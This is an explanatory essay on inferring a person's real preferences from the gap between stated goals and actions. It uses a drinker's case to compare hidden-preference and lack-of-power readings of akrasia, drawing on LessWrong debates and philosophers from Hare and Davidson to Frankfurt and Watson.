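# Reading a person's true values from a mismatch between stated goals and observed actions

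## Two explanations of the gap between what people say and what they do

People often say they want one thing and then do another. They resolve to save but keep spending, or sit down to study but read the news instead. Philosophers since antiquity have called one form of this akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person freely and intentionally acts against their own judgment of what is best. The gap matters to anyone trying to work out what a person values, such as an economist estimating what a policy is worth to people or an engineer building a program that learns a user's wishes, because the person's words and actions suggest different values.

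Nora, for example, has told a friend, her doctor and the assistant program that orders her groceries that she wants to stop drinking in the evening. She seems to mean it, but she drinks most evenings.

According to the hidden-preference reading, Nora prefers an evening with wine to one without it, and this preference, which she does not admit, outranks her stated goal of stopping. She talks about stopping for some other reason, such as keeping the good opinion of people who disapprove of her drinking. According to the lack-of-power reading, she does want to stop but cannot do so, or cannot do so reliably. By eight o'clock the craving is strong, or she is tired, or she has picked up the glass without thinking. A limit on what a person can do is a constraint, and it can be internal (attention, self-control) or external (money, time).

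Under the hidden-preference reading, a friend stops nagging Nora and brings a bottle to dinner, her doctor explains the risks and leaves the choice to her, and her assistant program keeps wine on the weekly order because she usually buys it. Under the lack-of-power reading, the friend suggests a walk at eight and leaves the bottle at home, the doctor offers treatment for the craving, and the program takes wine off the order and adds it back only if she confirms. A wrong guess either way does harm, since the program may keep supplying a habit Nora is trying to break or may treat an adult's choice as a symptom.

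Some simpler explanations need to be ruled out first. Nora may be lying to the doctor about intending to stop, just to end the conversation. A lie also conceals a preference, but Nora knows what it is and could report it. The hidden-preference explanation becomes difficult only when she believes what she says. She may also change her mind, wanting to stop in the morning but deciding by evening, on reflection, that the plan was silly. Her words and actions then agree at every moment, and the observer has compared what she said in the morning with what she did in the evening. She may also have a false belief, such as that two glasses with food do not count as drinking, and correcting it may be enough. Or the clinic she wants to attend may have a four-month waiting list, in which case she lacks the power to act on her goal for a reason anyone can check. The disputed cases are those in which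 any limit on her power to act is internal.

### Revealed preference and "higher-order" preference

Economists can infer a person's preferences from her choices. If she chooses *x* when she could have chosen *y*, she has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. The method also requires consistency, so she should not choose *y* on another occasion when she could have chosen *x*. A revealed preference is thus the preference that an observer attributes to a person by assuming that she chooses what she most wants among the options open to her.

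The procedure's answer for Nora depends on which options the observer puts into *S*. She drinks on most evenings, and if *S* = {drink, abstain}, it follows that she prefers drinking. But if she cannot abstain on a bad evening, then *S* = {drink}, and choosing the only option reveals nothing about her preferences. Someone watching her pour the glass cannot see whether she could have abstained.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that economists' use of preferences to explain and predict behaviour commits them to the view that preferences are mental, rather than the choices themselves. On his account, a preference is a person's comparison of options in light of everything that matters to her. Nora's nightly glass is therefore evidence about her preference, which an observer has to weigh along with her beliefs and abilities.

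Nora's defenders may say that she has a "higher-order" preference for sobriety, and her critics may say that her higher-order preference is for wine. Both can be right, because they use the phrase in different senses. In the strict sense, a higher-order preference is a preference about another preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wants of this kind second-order desires. Nora's wish to be rid of her craving is one, even though she drinks on most evenings. In the loose sense, a higher-order preference is one that outweighs a competitor, and "overriding" is a clearer word for this. If the hidden-preference reading is correct, Nora's liking for wine is overriding, but it is a preference about wine, not about her preferences, and she may not endorse it at all. Her drinking therefore does not show that she has a higher-order preference for wine in the strict sense.

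### Alexander's claim that the two theories describe one mechanism

In August 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, argued on the discussion site LessWrong that the two explanations do not disagree about any fact. He was responding to a reader, Bill Swift, who had wondered whether people who complain of akrasia are admitting that their real preferences differ from the ones they want to display. Swift (2009) wrote on his own blog, in *akrasia as revealed preference*, that people who do not do what they claim to want are lying, "definitely to others, and likely to yourself".

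The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar argument on the site Econlib (2007). He argued that much talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others approve of. He imagined a man who loses his wife and children through drink and sincerely prefers the drink. If the man says he was a fool, people pity him a little. If he says he likes whiskey better than his family, they are horrified. He can keep drinking either way, so he has good reason to say he was a fool.

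In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander (2009) called the hidden-preference reading the Cynic's Theory of akrasia. He contrasted it with the lack-of-power reading, which he called the Naive Theory, on which the drinker really wants to stop. He had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but he came to think it meaningless when he asked which part of the mind is supposed to prefer the whiskey.

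The deception did not seem to be conscious. When Alexander browsed the internet instead of studying, he never caught himself planning to make people think he was studious. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and some had worked. Dieters, he added, do not bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do they feel guilty. So if the stated goal is a signal to other people, the conscious mind believes it. Alexander thought this was to be expected, since fooling yourself first makes it easier to fool others, and he cited the idea that the conscious mind is the brain's public relations officer. He called the self-deception a classic finding of evolutionary psychology. One reader objected that it was a hypothesis with very little evidence, and Alexander supports it in the post mostly with introspection.

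Once the Cynic concedes that the drinker is sincere, the two theories start to look alike. In the Naive Theory an unconscious force hijacks the drinker's actions, while in the Cynic's Theory the conscious mind hijacks his thoughts. In both, the conscious mind determines the signal and the unconscious mind determines the action. Alexander argued that all that remains is to decide which preference to call "real" and sympathise with. Economists lean towards the Cynic's view because purchases drive the economy. Alexander complained that the term "revealed preference" is already biased towards that view, as though buying something removed a false belief about what one wants.

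He thought the choice also had political consequences, and gave the example of a wealthy woman who belongs to environmental organisations and favours higher taxes for conservation, but cannot bring herself to give up a car that burns a lot of fuel. This example is weaker than Nora's because the woman may have no conflict to explain. As a reader pointed out, one car makes no noticeable difference to the environment, so she can consistently want a law that binds everyone and decline to make the sacrifice alone.

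Another commenter, pjeby, rejected the division of the mind that both theories assume. In pjeby's view, the drunk prefers to drink and also prefers that others not think so. Both preferences belong to a single set, and saying one thing while doing another may be the best compromise his brain has found. Alexander answered with a distinction he credited to Patri Friedman, between wanting and wanting to want. By "conscious" he meant the things he wants to want and would do more of with infinite willpower. His case then rests on second-order preferences and depends much less on whether the mind contains two agents.

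A third reader uses an example about rats to suggest that the gap can arise without any conflict of preferences. A hungry rat sees food beyond an electrified floor. A clever rat crosses at once, because it will have to cross eventually and waiting only adds hunger to the shock. A duller rat waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would. A very stupid rat compares its pain now with its pain one step onto the floor, finds the step worse every time, and starves. All three want to avoid hunger and shocks, but they decide differently. An observer who assumed that each rat does what it most wants would conclude that the third prefers to starve.

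### Whether the unconscious side deserves a hearing

Alexander sided with the Naive Theory in a brief argument at the end of his post. He argued that conscious minds are potentially rational, informed by morality and capable of experience, while unconscious minds are not, so there is no reason to care what unconscious minds think.

Alexander had at first linked the economist Robin Hanson to the Cynic's view, but Hanson replied in the thread under Alexander's post that he had never called the unconscious right and the conscious wrong. He wanted a compromise between them. He had argued that spring, in *Prefer Peace* (2009), that no side of a divided mind is strong enough to win cleanly, so each can expect more from a deal than from all-out conflict. Caplan objected that some parties may be better at fighting than at bargaining, and that one willing combatant is enough for a war. Hanson granted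 that deals can be hard to enforce and that showing interest in one may send the wrong signal, but he held that for every conflict there is some deal that both parties would do better to accept. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that nobody can be neutral, since even promoting peace means opposing those who want total victory, and that Hanson should simply try to be right. Hanson's claim may well be true of Nora, who could agree with herself to keep wine for Saturdays. But she may not be able to keep to that deal on a Tuesday, and if the lack-of-power reading is correct, the deal will fail for that reason.

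Hanson respects the unavowed side because of his account of what minds are for. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* he describes a social mind as balancing good decisions against a good image. When the balance differs between kinds of task, some inconsistency can be useful. According to *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, people therefore have a "far" mode of thought, designed more for talking, in which they embrace abstract ideals, and a "near" mode, designed more for doing, in which they pursue their usual ends and tend to ignore those ideals. His evidence includes a 2002 experiment by Verplanken and Holland, in which people who had not first been reminded of environmental values did not choose products that fitted those values. They may have quietly preferred the other products. Or the values may not have come to mind when they chose, which would be a limit of attention and would favour the lack-of-power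 reading.

In the 2009 thread, Hanson asked Alexander why unconscious minds could not be rational or have experiences. He argued that Alexander assumed the answer by calling conscious goals the person's and unconscious goals merely the genome's. Alexander replied that his unconscious made him flee supposedly haunted houses and kept him from asking women out. He saw these as crude applications of old rules about danger and status, made by an unconscious that could not detect that the rules no longer fitted. It also valued one photogenic American above a starving Ethiopian. Because he had obsessive-compulsive disorder, some part of his brain would also push him to close a door eighty-two times. He saw no reason to give miswired circuits the respect he owed a person.

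Hanson objected that these were one man's conscious opinions about his own unconscious, and that claiming one system is better than another requires evidence about both. Alexander replied that by this standard nobody could call a creationist wrong, since that judgment also comes from the conscious mind. The reply has some force, but Alexander had defined the unconscious self as the source of his failures to carry out his conscious wishes. That definition picks out the times when inclination spoiled a good plan, and makes the times when it improved a bad one look like failures too. Another reader described such a case. Three days before an exam, this reader planned to stay home and study, and had changed a Facebook password to a random one to keep from logging in. A friend called, the two went out, and the exam went very well. The same reader thought the opposite outcome was far more common,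 and suggested asking which choice leaves a person feeling better afterwards.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave the dispute a more exact form in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (December 2009), which describes an agent with two parts. The master, standing for the unconscious, wants health, sex, status and power. The slave, standing for the conscious mind, wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. The master rewards and punishes the slave and can rewrite its values, but it controls action only through the slave, which does all the acting and talking and normally does not know that the master exists. Such an agent may love number theory for its own sake while mathematics brings it status, then one day find mathematics a waste of time and go into politics. It can seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose the altruism once its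 power is secure.

Dai asked whose preferences someone should extract from this agent in order to serve it. If the agent is one individual, the master's values look like its true values and the slave's look like means to them. If only conscious beings count morally, the slave's values are the ones to extract, but these change whenever the master revises them, so the result depends on when they are extracted. Dai thought a compromise between master and slave was closest to Hanson's view, but admitted that he did not understand the rationale for it.

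The model reverses Alexander's picture, in which the unconscious side controls action. Dai's slave says what it wants and then does it. He noted that the model completely ignores akrasia, so its agent would never say it wanted to stop drinking and then drink that evening for lack of self-control. A hidden preference instead appears over months or years, as a change in the agent's sincere goals. One of Dai's readers also doubted that the master could really adjust pain to suit its purposes, arguing that if it could, torture would not hurt when pain served no purpose.

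*Evolution of Self Control* (Jimenez Gomez, 2023) uses an economic model with a similar structure to explain why the two parts conflict at all. In the model, evolution is a "Principal" that chooses what System 2, the deliberate part of the mind, will value. If the Principal could give System 2 unbiased values, the two parts would not conflict and self-control would have no role. Jimenez Gomez assumes that it cannot, because System 2's values cannot take in every relevant variable, while System 2 knows more than the Principal about local social norms. If minds came about roughly this way, neither part simply knows better than the other, which gives Hanson's compromise some of the rationale that Dai found missing.

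Two years after his first post, Alexander defended the conscious side again with a new argument. He argued that one should negotiate only with something that has preferences, and that the unconscious has only tendencies. When he is on a diet and a cookie lies in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. If there were no cookie, only a red button that would teleport one into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would readily press a green button that removed the urge itself. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse a button that removed the wish. Alexander compared giving in to an urge to the controlled burning of a forest, which may be prudent but is not done out of fairness to the fire. He conceded that conscious ideals do only a little better, since people who believe that helping others matters most still give away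 much less than half their income.

Readers found the contrast too neat. One noted that someone who craves heroin does not wait for it to appear, but will invent new ways of getting it. The same reader would still press a button that ended the craving. By Alexander's standard, seeking out the drug makes such a craving a preference, but being willing to end the craving makes it an urge. Nora's case may be mixed in the same way, if she drives out to buy wine when there is none at home and would also be glad to lose the taste for it.

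### Whether the two theories predict the same behaviour

In the 2009 post, Alexander used the buttons to argue that the urge to eat is not a preference, which a Cynic would deny. But if the Cynic's and Naive theories differ only in which preference counts as real, no experiment with buttons should help decide between them.

The equivalence depends on the premise that the conscious part controls everything Nora says and the unconscious part controls everything she does. If so, both theories describe the same mechanism and make the same predictions. Alexander used this argument against Caplan, who had written an Econlib post about stickK, a company that some Yale academics were about to launch. Its customers would pledge money and lose it if they missed a target, such as a certain weight. Caplan predicted that stickK would remain a niche business because most alcoholics and obese people do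 not want to change. Alexander answered that a lack of customers proves nothing unless the balance of power between the two parts is different when people decide whether to sign up.

It may well be different. At breakfast Nora has no craving, and a form she signs then can bind her at eight in the evening. Alexander's own testimony is also evidence against the premise. Trying out a technique in secret is an action, and if the unconscious part controlled every action, it would not have let him try, let alone succeed. So the conscious part controls some conduct some of the time, and the theories can differ on when.

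Caplan's drunk knows what he prefers, so he should make no effort to stop when nobody is watching. Alexander's secret efforts are therefore evidence that he was not a case of that kind, though he conceded that he might be lying about them to look good. They are weaker evidence against Swift's version, in which the person believes the signal, because a sincere believer may also try in private. A change of audience is a better test. If Nora moves to a town where everyone drinks wine with dinner and nobody minds, her goal should fade if she held it for approval, but not if she held it because of her liver. In *Toward Honest Ideals*, Hanson quotes research in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private, which suggests that an audience can change what people do. But the study was about helping, so it doesn't show how much of a drinker's wish to stop works the same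 way.

Suppose the doctor offers Nora a pill that ends the craving, at no cost and without anyone knowing. The lack-of-power explanation predicts that she takes it, while the hidden-preference explanation predicts that she leaves it in the drawer or stops taking it once it begins to work. Alexander's green button is an imagined version of the same experiment, and he reports that he would press it. One of his readers, however, reported hating procrastination but avoiding techniques against it for fear that they might work. Each explanation may be true of some people.

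Contracts like stickK's are harder to interpret than Caplan supposed. Michael Sullivan, a reader of his Econlib post, pointed out that such a contract only increases an incentive. Someone who truly wants to change but can't already has an incentive that isn't working, and may expect to keep failing and lose the money too. Low demand for the contracts therefore fits both explanations. High demand would be hard to reconcile with the hidden-preference explanation, especially if the contracts worked. Another reader agreed to pay $20 for every missed gym visit, with their mother as enforcer, and missed two or three in four or five months.

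*Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, extends the standard economic theory of choice to cover one form of akratic choice and works out which observable choices would reveal it. A theory of akrasia can therefore be tested against behaviour, provided that it specifies exactly how the weakness operates. The Cynic's and Naive theories do not specify this, so defenders of either can keep it after a failed prediction by changing their account of who controls what. If Nora takes the pill, for example, a Cynic can reply that she preferred drinking only while she craved it.

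Alexander's argument about sympathy was stronger. Suppose Nora takes the pill in secret and stops drinking. He would say she is free of an urge that was never worth taking into account. Hanson could still ask what the evenings with wine had given her, and whether she now gets it another way.

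## Philosophical arguments about inability and endorsement

According to the lack-of-power reading, Nora cannot leave the bottle alone some evenings. But nobody forces her to drink. She pours the wine and drinks it on purpose, and she would put it down if the fire alarm went off. Philosophers have tried to work out what "cannot" could mean in such a case, and how Nora differs from someone who could have stopped and didn't. They have also argued about which of her conflicting preferences to count as hers. Anyone who wants to respect her wishes has to decide this, even if they know exactly what she is able to do.

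### Hare's choice between insincerity and inability

Some philosophers deny that people ever freely act against their own judgment of what is best. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in 1952, with an argument about what the word "ought" is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows for Nora:

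1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought not to drink tonight" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me not drink tonight."
4. Anyone who assents to a judgment must also assent to what it entails, so if Nora sincerely judges that she ought not to drink, she assents to the command.
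5. To assent sincerely to a command to oneself is to obey it, provided that the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able.

It follows that if Nora could have refrained but drank anyway, she did not really judge that she ought to refrain. Hare meant this as a matter of logic, not just as a claim that actions are better evidence than words.

That leaves only two explanations of Nora's behaviour. She may have been unable to refrain, like Medea in Greek tragedy, whom Hare regarded as helpless against her own emotions. Or she may have used "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinions carry weight, would say she ought to stop, without sharing their standards herself. This resembles the hidden-preference reading, but a person who talks this way need not be deceiving others or herself.

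Hare's conclusion also resembles the economists' method of revealed preference and shares its weakness, because he can learn what Nora judges best only if he knows what she was able to do. An observer who accepted his argument would study Nora's abilities and treat her promises and regrets as, at most, clues to what she could do.

J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, described a case in the 1950s that seems to fit neither explanation. An ice-cream bombe is served at a college dinner, cut into one segment for each person at High Table. Austin is very fond of ice cream and takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he does not snatch the pieces or wolf them down. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

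Austin's calm does not prove that he could have stopped at one piece, since a heavy smoker can also light a cigarette calmly. But it is still a problem for Hare, because Medea seems overwhelmed, whereas the only evidence that Austin was helpless would be that he took a second piece. If Hare accepts that as enough evidence, no action could count against his theory.

Hare replied that it would be worse to deny any special connection between judging something best and doing it. Without one, choosing what one thinks worse would be no stranger than passing over the roundest stone on the ground and picking up another. In 1979 the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that, on such a view, thinking about what it would be best to do is like thinking about what it would be chic to do, which affects only people who care about being chic. Nora's drinking would then hardly need explaining, but she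 thinks it does.

### Davidson's definition and the problem of evidence

Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to keep a connection between judgment and action that was loose enough to allow weakness of will, which he called incontinence. By his definition, a person who does *b* acts incontinently if and only if:

- she does *b* intentionally;
- she believes that an alternative, *a*, is open to her;
- she judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*.

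Nora could meet the second condition by wrongly believing that she can abstain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* points out, Davidson seems also to have required that the action be free and uncompelled, although his definition doesn't use those terms. His definition therefore doesn't help an observer tell whether Nora is weak-willed or compelled.

Davidson was certain that incontinent actions occur. He thought that people doubt it because they find two principles plausible:

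- **P1.** A person who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, will do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** A person who judges *a* better than *b* wants *a* more than *b*.

Let *a* be abstaining and *b* be drinking. If Nora judges abstaining better, then by P2 she wants it more. If she also thinks she is free to do either, then by P1 she will not intentionally drink. But she does intentionally drink, so it seems she never judged abstaining better.

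Davidson kept both principles and avoided the conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. "All things considered, abstaining is better" is conditional, because it is about what her reasons support when taken together. "Abstaining is better" is unconditional, and P2 applies only to unconditional judgments. The encyclopedia entry compares the weak-willed person to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Nora can likewise see that her reasons favour abstaining without concluding that abstaining is better. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to drink, such as the taste, but she doesn't consider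 it good enough.

Bratman objected to Davidson with an example close to Nora's. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend says that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have drawn the conclusion that Davidson's weak-willed person never reaches, and Davidson has to deny that Sam has drawn it. This is a smaller version of Hare's difficulty, since both philosophers must reject a lucid drinker's account of his own opinion because he is drinking.

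Other philosophers avoid the difficulty by rejecting P2. Alfred Mele holds that the strength of a person's desire can fail to match their own assessment of its object, for example because a reward is close at hand. Sam's report can then be true. But if the desire that moved Sam was far stronger than his assessment of the wine warranted, it becomes harder to explain in what sense he drank freely.

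Sam may instead have changed his mind. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks why anyone should trust a person's words over her behaviour as evidence of what she thinks she has most reason to do. Nora might think at breakfast that abstaining is better, think at eight that evening that drinking is better, and return to her first view the next morning. Such a pattern is plausible given the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that rewards become disproportionately attractive as they get closer.

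Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him risqué stories. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. One night at a party he tells one, and immediately regrets it. If he had changed his mind, he would have dropped a well-founded, long-held judgment for reasons he could easily see were bad, with no new information, and then returned to it immediately. That would be at least as irrational as acting against his judgment, and it is a more complicated explanation. So an observer who wants to avoid attributing needless irrationality to the lawyer should conclude that he acted against his judgment.

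This makes several observable facts about Nora relevant: how long she has wanted to stop, whether she can give good reasons for stopping, whether she learned anything new at eight o'clock, and how soon she regrets the first glass. Her case is less clear than the lawyer's because she drinks most evenings, while he slipped once. A reversal at the same hour every night may have a regular cause, such as tiredness, that affects her judgment as well as her behaviour. She has probably changed her mind for the evening if she defends the drink while holding it, but probably hasn't if she says what Sam said.

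### Watson's challenge about the power to resist

Even if Nora acts against a judgment she still holds, she may not have been able to act on it. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), Gary Watson imagined a woman who intentionally takes a drink that she ought not to take because it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. Smith (2009) takes up the example in *Rational Capacities*. Watson distinguished three versions of it, and her drinking looks the same in each. If she is reckless, she accepts the consequences and acts on her own judgment. If she is weak or compulsive, she drinks against her judgment, but only the compulsive woman does so because of a desire she cannot resist.

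Watson agreed that people can knowingly act against their better judgment, but he doubted the common belief that a weak-willed person, unlike a compulsive one, could have resisted. If she could have, something must explain why she didn't. If she chose not to resist, Watson argued, she must have changed her judgment about what to do, which makes her reckless rather than weak. If she misjudged how much effort it would take and made too little, her fault was an error of estimation, not weakness. If she did neither, it is hard to see any explanation except that she was unable to resist, and in that case the usual way of separating weakness from compulsion fails.

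Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, denies that choosing not to act on a judgment means having changed it. He argues that Watson relies on a "principle of closure of evaluation" that can fail. It might fail if Nora thinks an evening without wine would be best but never forms a view on whether it is worth an hour of resisting the urge to drink. She could then decline to make the effort without changing her judgment about the evening. If Wall is right, weakness can again be explained in a familiar way, by saying that her desire to drink was stronger than her desire to do what she judged best. But the same is true of a compulsive drinker, so it remains unclear whether Nora could have resisted.

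Watson distinguished weakness of will from compulsion by appealing to normal capacities of self-control. A weak-willed person gives in because she has failed to develop capacities that people normally have, while a compulsive person has a desire that she could not resist even with those capacities. Two drinkers may be equally unable to stop drinking tonight, yet one is weak and the other compulsive, because normal self-control would have enabled only the first to stop.

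This account explains why people blame the weak, who should have learned to do better. It is less useful for working out what Nora wants. On Watson's account, she lacks the power to abstain at eight o'clock whether she is weak or compulsive, so her drinking is no evidence of whether she prefers to drink or abstain. The distinction between weakness and compulsion does matter for her treatment. If she is weak, she may need to learn how other people handle a craving, such as by leaving the kitchen or ringing a friend. If she is compulsive, these methods will not be enough and she may need medication. The relevant evidence is how people with ordinary self-control cope with cravings like hers, and whether she improves with practice. This evidence is hard to get because nobody can give another person Nora's craving and observe how they respond.

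Many people would still insist that Nora could have abstained if she had used the self-control she has. Smith distinguishes failing to exercise a rational capacity from lacking it. Responsibility depends on the difference, but he concedes to Watson that the idea of an unexercised capacity is much harder to make sense of than it looks. Nora's other evenings offer some evidence of whether she had the capacity. If she poured nothing last Tuesday, when her craving was as strong and she was as tired, it would be odd to say that she had no capacity to abstain on Wednesday. A sceptic can always reply that something must have been different on Wednesday, since she drank, but this reply becomes less convincing with each comparable evening on which she abstained.

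### Compulsion as a false belief or as a desire without a purpose

Huoranszki (2011), in *Weakness and compulsion*, defends the common-sense view that compulsive people cannot control their actions by their choices. He thinks Watson overlooked this view by treating both weakness and compulsion as the result of conflicting motives. Huoranszki instead sees compulsion as a cognitive failure, because compulsive people have a distorted view of what they can do. He also holds that, unlike weak-willed people, they do not desire to do what they do.

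Nora's beliefs about herself then become evidence. Each morning she could estimate her chance of getting through the evening without wine, and the doctor could compare her estimates with what happens. If she always puts the chance at zero but manages it one evening in five, she is underestimating her abilities, and seeing the record might help her. But the rest of the account does not fit her well. She likes wine and looks forward to the first glass, so she seems to desire to drink it. Huoranszki would presumably call her weak-willed, even if she also underestimates her self-control.

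In August Gorman's *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, both involve acting on one desire while most wanting to act on another. Gorman distinguishes them by what the person would be aiming at in acting on the desire, whereas most philosophers, according to Gorman, look at how far she could have resisted it. On Gorman's account, she acts compulsively if the desire moves her by sheer force, or if she gives in merely to be rid of it. She is weak-willed if, on reflecting at that moment, she would also want to act on it for some further purpose, and this fact is suitably related to why she acts.

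The further purpose can be slight. Gorman considers a person who drinks mainly to silence the urge but also, to a very small degree, because she wants to relax and thinks the drink will help. On this account she is weak-willed, and others can blame her for drinking. Gorman admits that this verdict may seem harsh and suggests that actions could be more or less compulsive, depending on how much each motive contributes. The purpose must also contribute to the action. A man who has gambled compulsively for years and today feels a slight interest in winning some money is still gambling compulsively if that interest has nothing to do with why he plays.

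On this account, a desire can count as compulsive even when it is easy to resist. Gorman describes a woman with Tourette syndrome who feels an urge to utter a slur that expresses nothing she thinks. She could, with some effort, hold it in until she is out of earshot, but she lets it out because waiting is uncomfortable. Gorman holds her responsible for failing to delay the slur, but not for the slur itself in the way a bigot would be. Whether a desire is alien to a person is therefore separate from how hard it is to resist, and she may find it very hard to resist a desire she partly approves of.

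If Gorman is right, an observer should ask what Nora gets from the wine. She may savour it, or she may swallow it quickly and feel only relief that the craving has gone. She may lose interest on evenings when she has relaxed in some other way. If she drinks partly to relax, neither of the original readings describes her well. She wants to stop, as she says, and fails, but she also wants to relax. She may not mention this second wish, and she partly approves of it, though it doesn't outrank her goal. Removing the wine from her grocery order would then help with her stated goal but leave her wish to relax unmet.

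Gorman also warns that philosophers' standard examples of compulsion may be misdescribed. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps checking the oven may believe that checking prevents a fire, in which case no desire is forcing her to act against her will. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has argued that many people with addictions use drugs because they have no other effective way to cope with a separate psychiatric disorder. If Nora drinks because nothing else quiets her anxiety, she may be choosing the best option she has, and a lecture on willpower would not give her a better one.

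### Frankfurt's three addicts

Evidence that Nora cannot stop would not show that she wants to stop. Harry Frankfurt made this point in a 1971 essay about what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in the anthology *Free Will*, together with his own 1975 reply, "Free Agency".

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and he calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act her will. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire, such as Nora's wish to be rid of her craving. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take it. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt says she has a second-order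 volition. He regards having such volitions as essential to being a person.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom inevitably give in. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but fails every time. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug, because he has taken sides against the craving. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he has no second-order volition and does not care which desire wins. He can still reason about how to get what he wants. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade.

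The three addicts differ in what they do about the craving itself, which a record of their doses would not show. The unwilling addict tries to weaken it, the willing addict would try to restore it, and the wanton does neither. For Nora, how often she drinks therefore matters less than whether she has looked for treatment and what she does in a week when the craving happens to be mild. She resembles the unwilling addict if she skips the wine that week and is pleased, and the willing one if she walks past a wine shop to work up a thirst.

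The willing addict complicates the choice between the two readings. He cannot stop, and would not stop if he could. Frankfurt says that his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted, but that he takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him. If such a man told his doctor that he wished to quit, evidence of his helplessness would seem to confirm the lack-of-power reading, but it would be misleading because he also has no preference for stopping.

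An observer also can't settle which addict Nora resembles by asking her. Frankfurt allows that people can have desires they are unaware of or sincerely deny having. He also thinks they can be as conflicted and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about any others. Nora may sincerely but wrongly say that she wishes the craving would go away. A supporter of the hidden-preference reading could therefore accept all of Frankfurt's theory and still maintain that Nora is a willing addict who thinks she is an unwilling one.

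### Watson's objection and his account of valuing

In 1975 Watson asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. If Nora wants wine, wants to abstain, and also wants her desire to abstain to prevail, the conflict involves three desires instead of two. She might not care whether her second-order desire prevails, and then she would be a wanton one level up. A third-order desire to be moved by the second-order one would raise the same problem.

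Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He held that it stops when a person identifies herself decisively with one of her first-order desires, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to form desires of a higher order. If the commitment itself stops the regress, he added, the hierarchy seems unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. They usually first ask what is most worth doing, and only later, if at all, which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

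Watson instead follows Plato in distinguishing valuing something from desiring it. A mother with a screaming baby may feel a sudden urge to drown it in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good at all in what they want. According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say make for a good and defensible life, when she is calm and not deceiving herself. These values form her valuational system, and whatever moves her to act forms her motivational system. She acts unfreely when her motivational system moves her to act against her values.

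More often, people see some good in what they give up. Watson contrasts a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first thinks he is losing something, though he gains more, while the second sees no loss. Nora may resemble either of them. If she thinks that good wine is one of the pleasures of life but that her liver matters more, she loses something by stopping, and a friend could help by finding something else that makes dinner enjoyable. If she sees nothing good in the wine, she only needs the craving to end. On Watson's account, the answer to Hanson's question of what the evenings with wine had given her depends partly on what she values about them, not just on her desire for them.

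An observer who adopts this view would give more weight to what Nora says when she is calm than to what she says at eight o'clock. Watson notes that a desire can affect a person's judgment so that its object seems worthwhile only while she wants it. The observer would also check that Nora's professed value sometimes affects what she does. If it never inclined her to act in suitable circumstances, Watson would take that as evidence that she did not hold it. He concedes, however, that valuing and desiring are hard to distinguish by behaviour, because people are disposed to pursue both what they value and what they merely want.

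Guilt is an unreliable sign of what a person values. Watson describes people who grew up believing that divorce is wicked and who still recoil from it, though they no longer see any justification for staying married. They experience the aversion as a moral objection and feel guilty when they act against it, but it isn't one of their values. Nora's wish to stop drinking could have the same origin. If she grew up among strict teetotallers, she might on reflection approve of a glass of wine with dinner and still feel ashamed of it every night. Her drinking would then express her values, and her stated goal would be a product of her upbringing.

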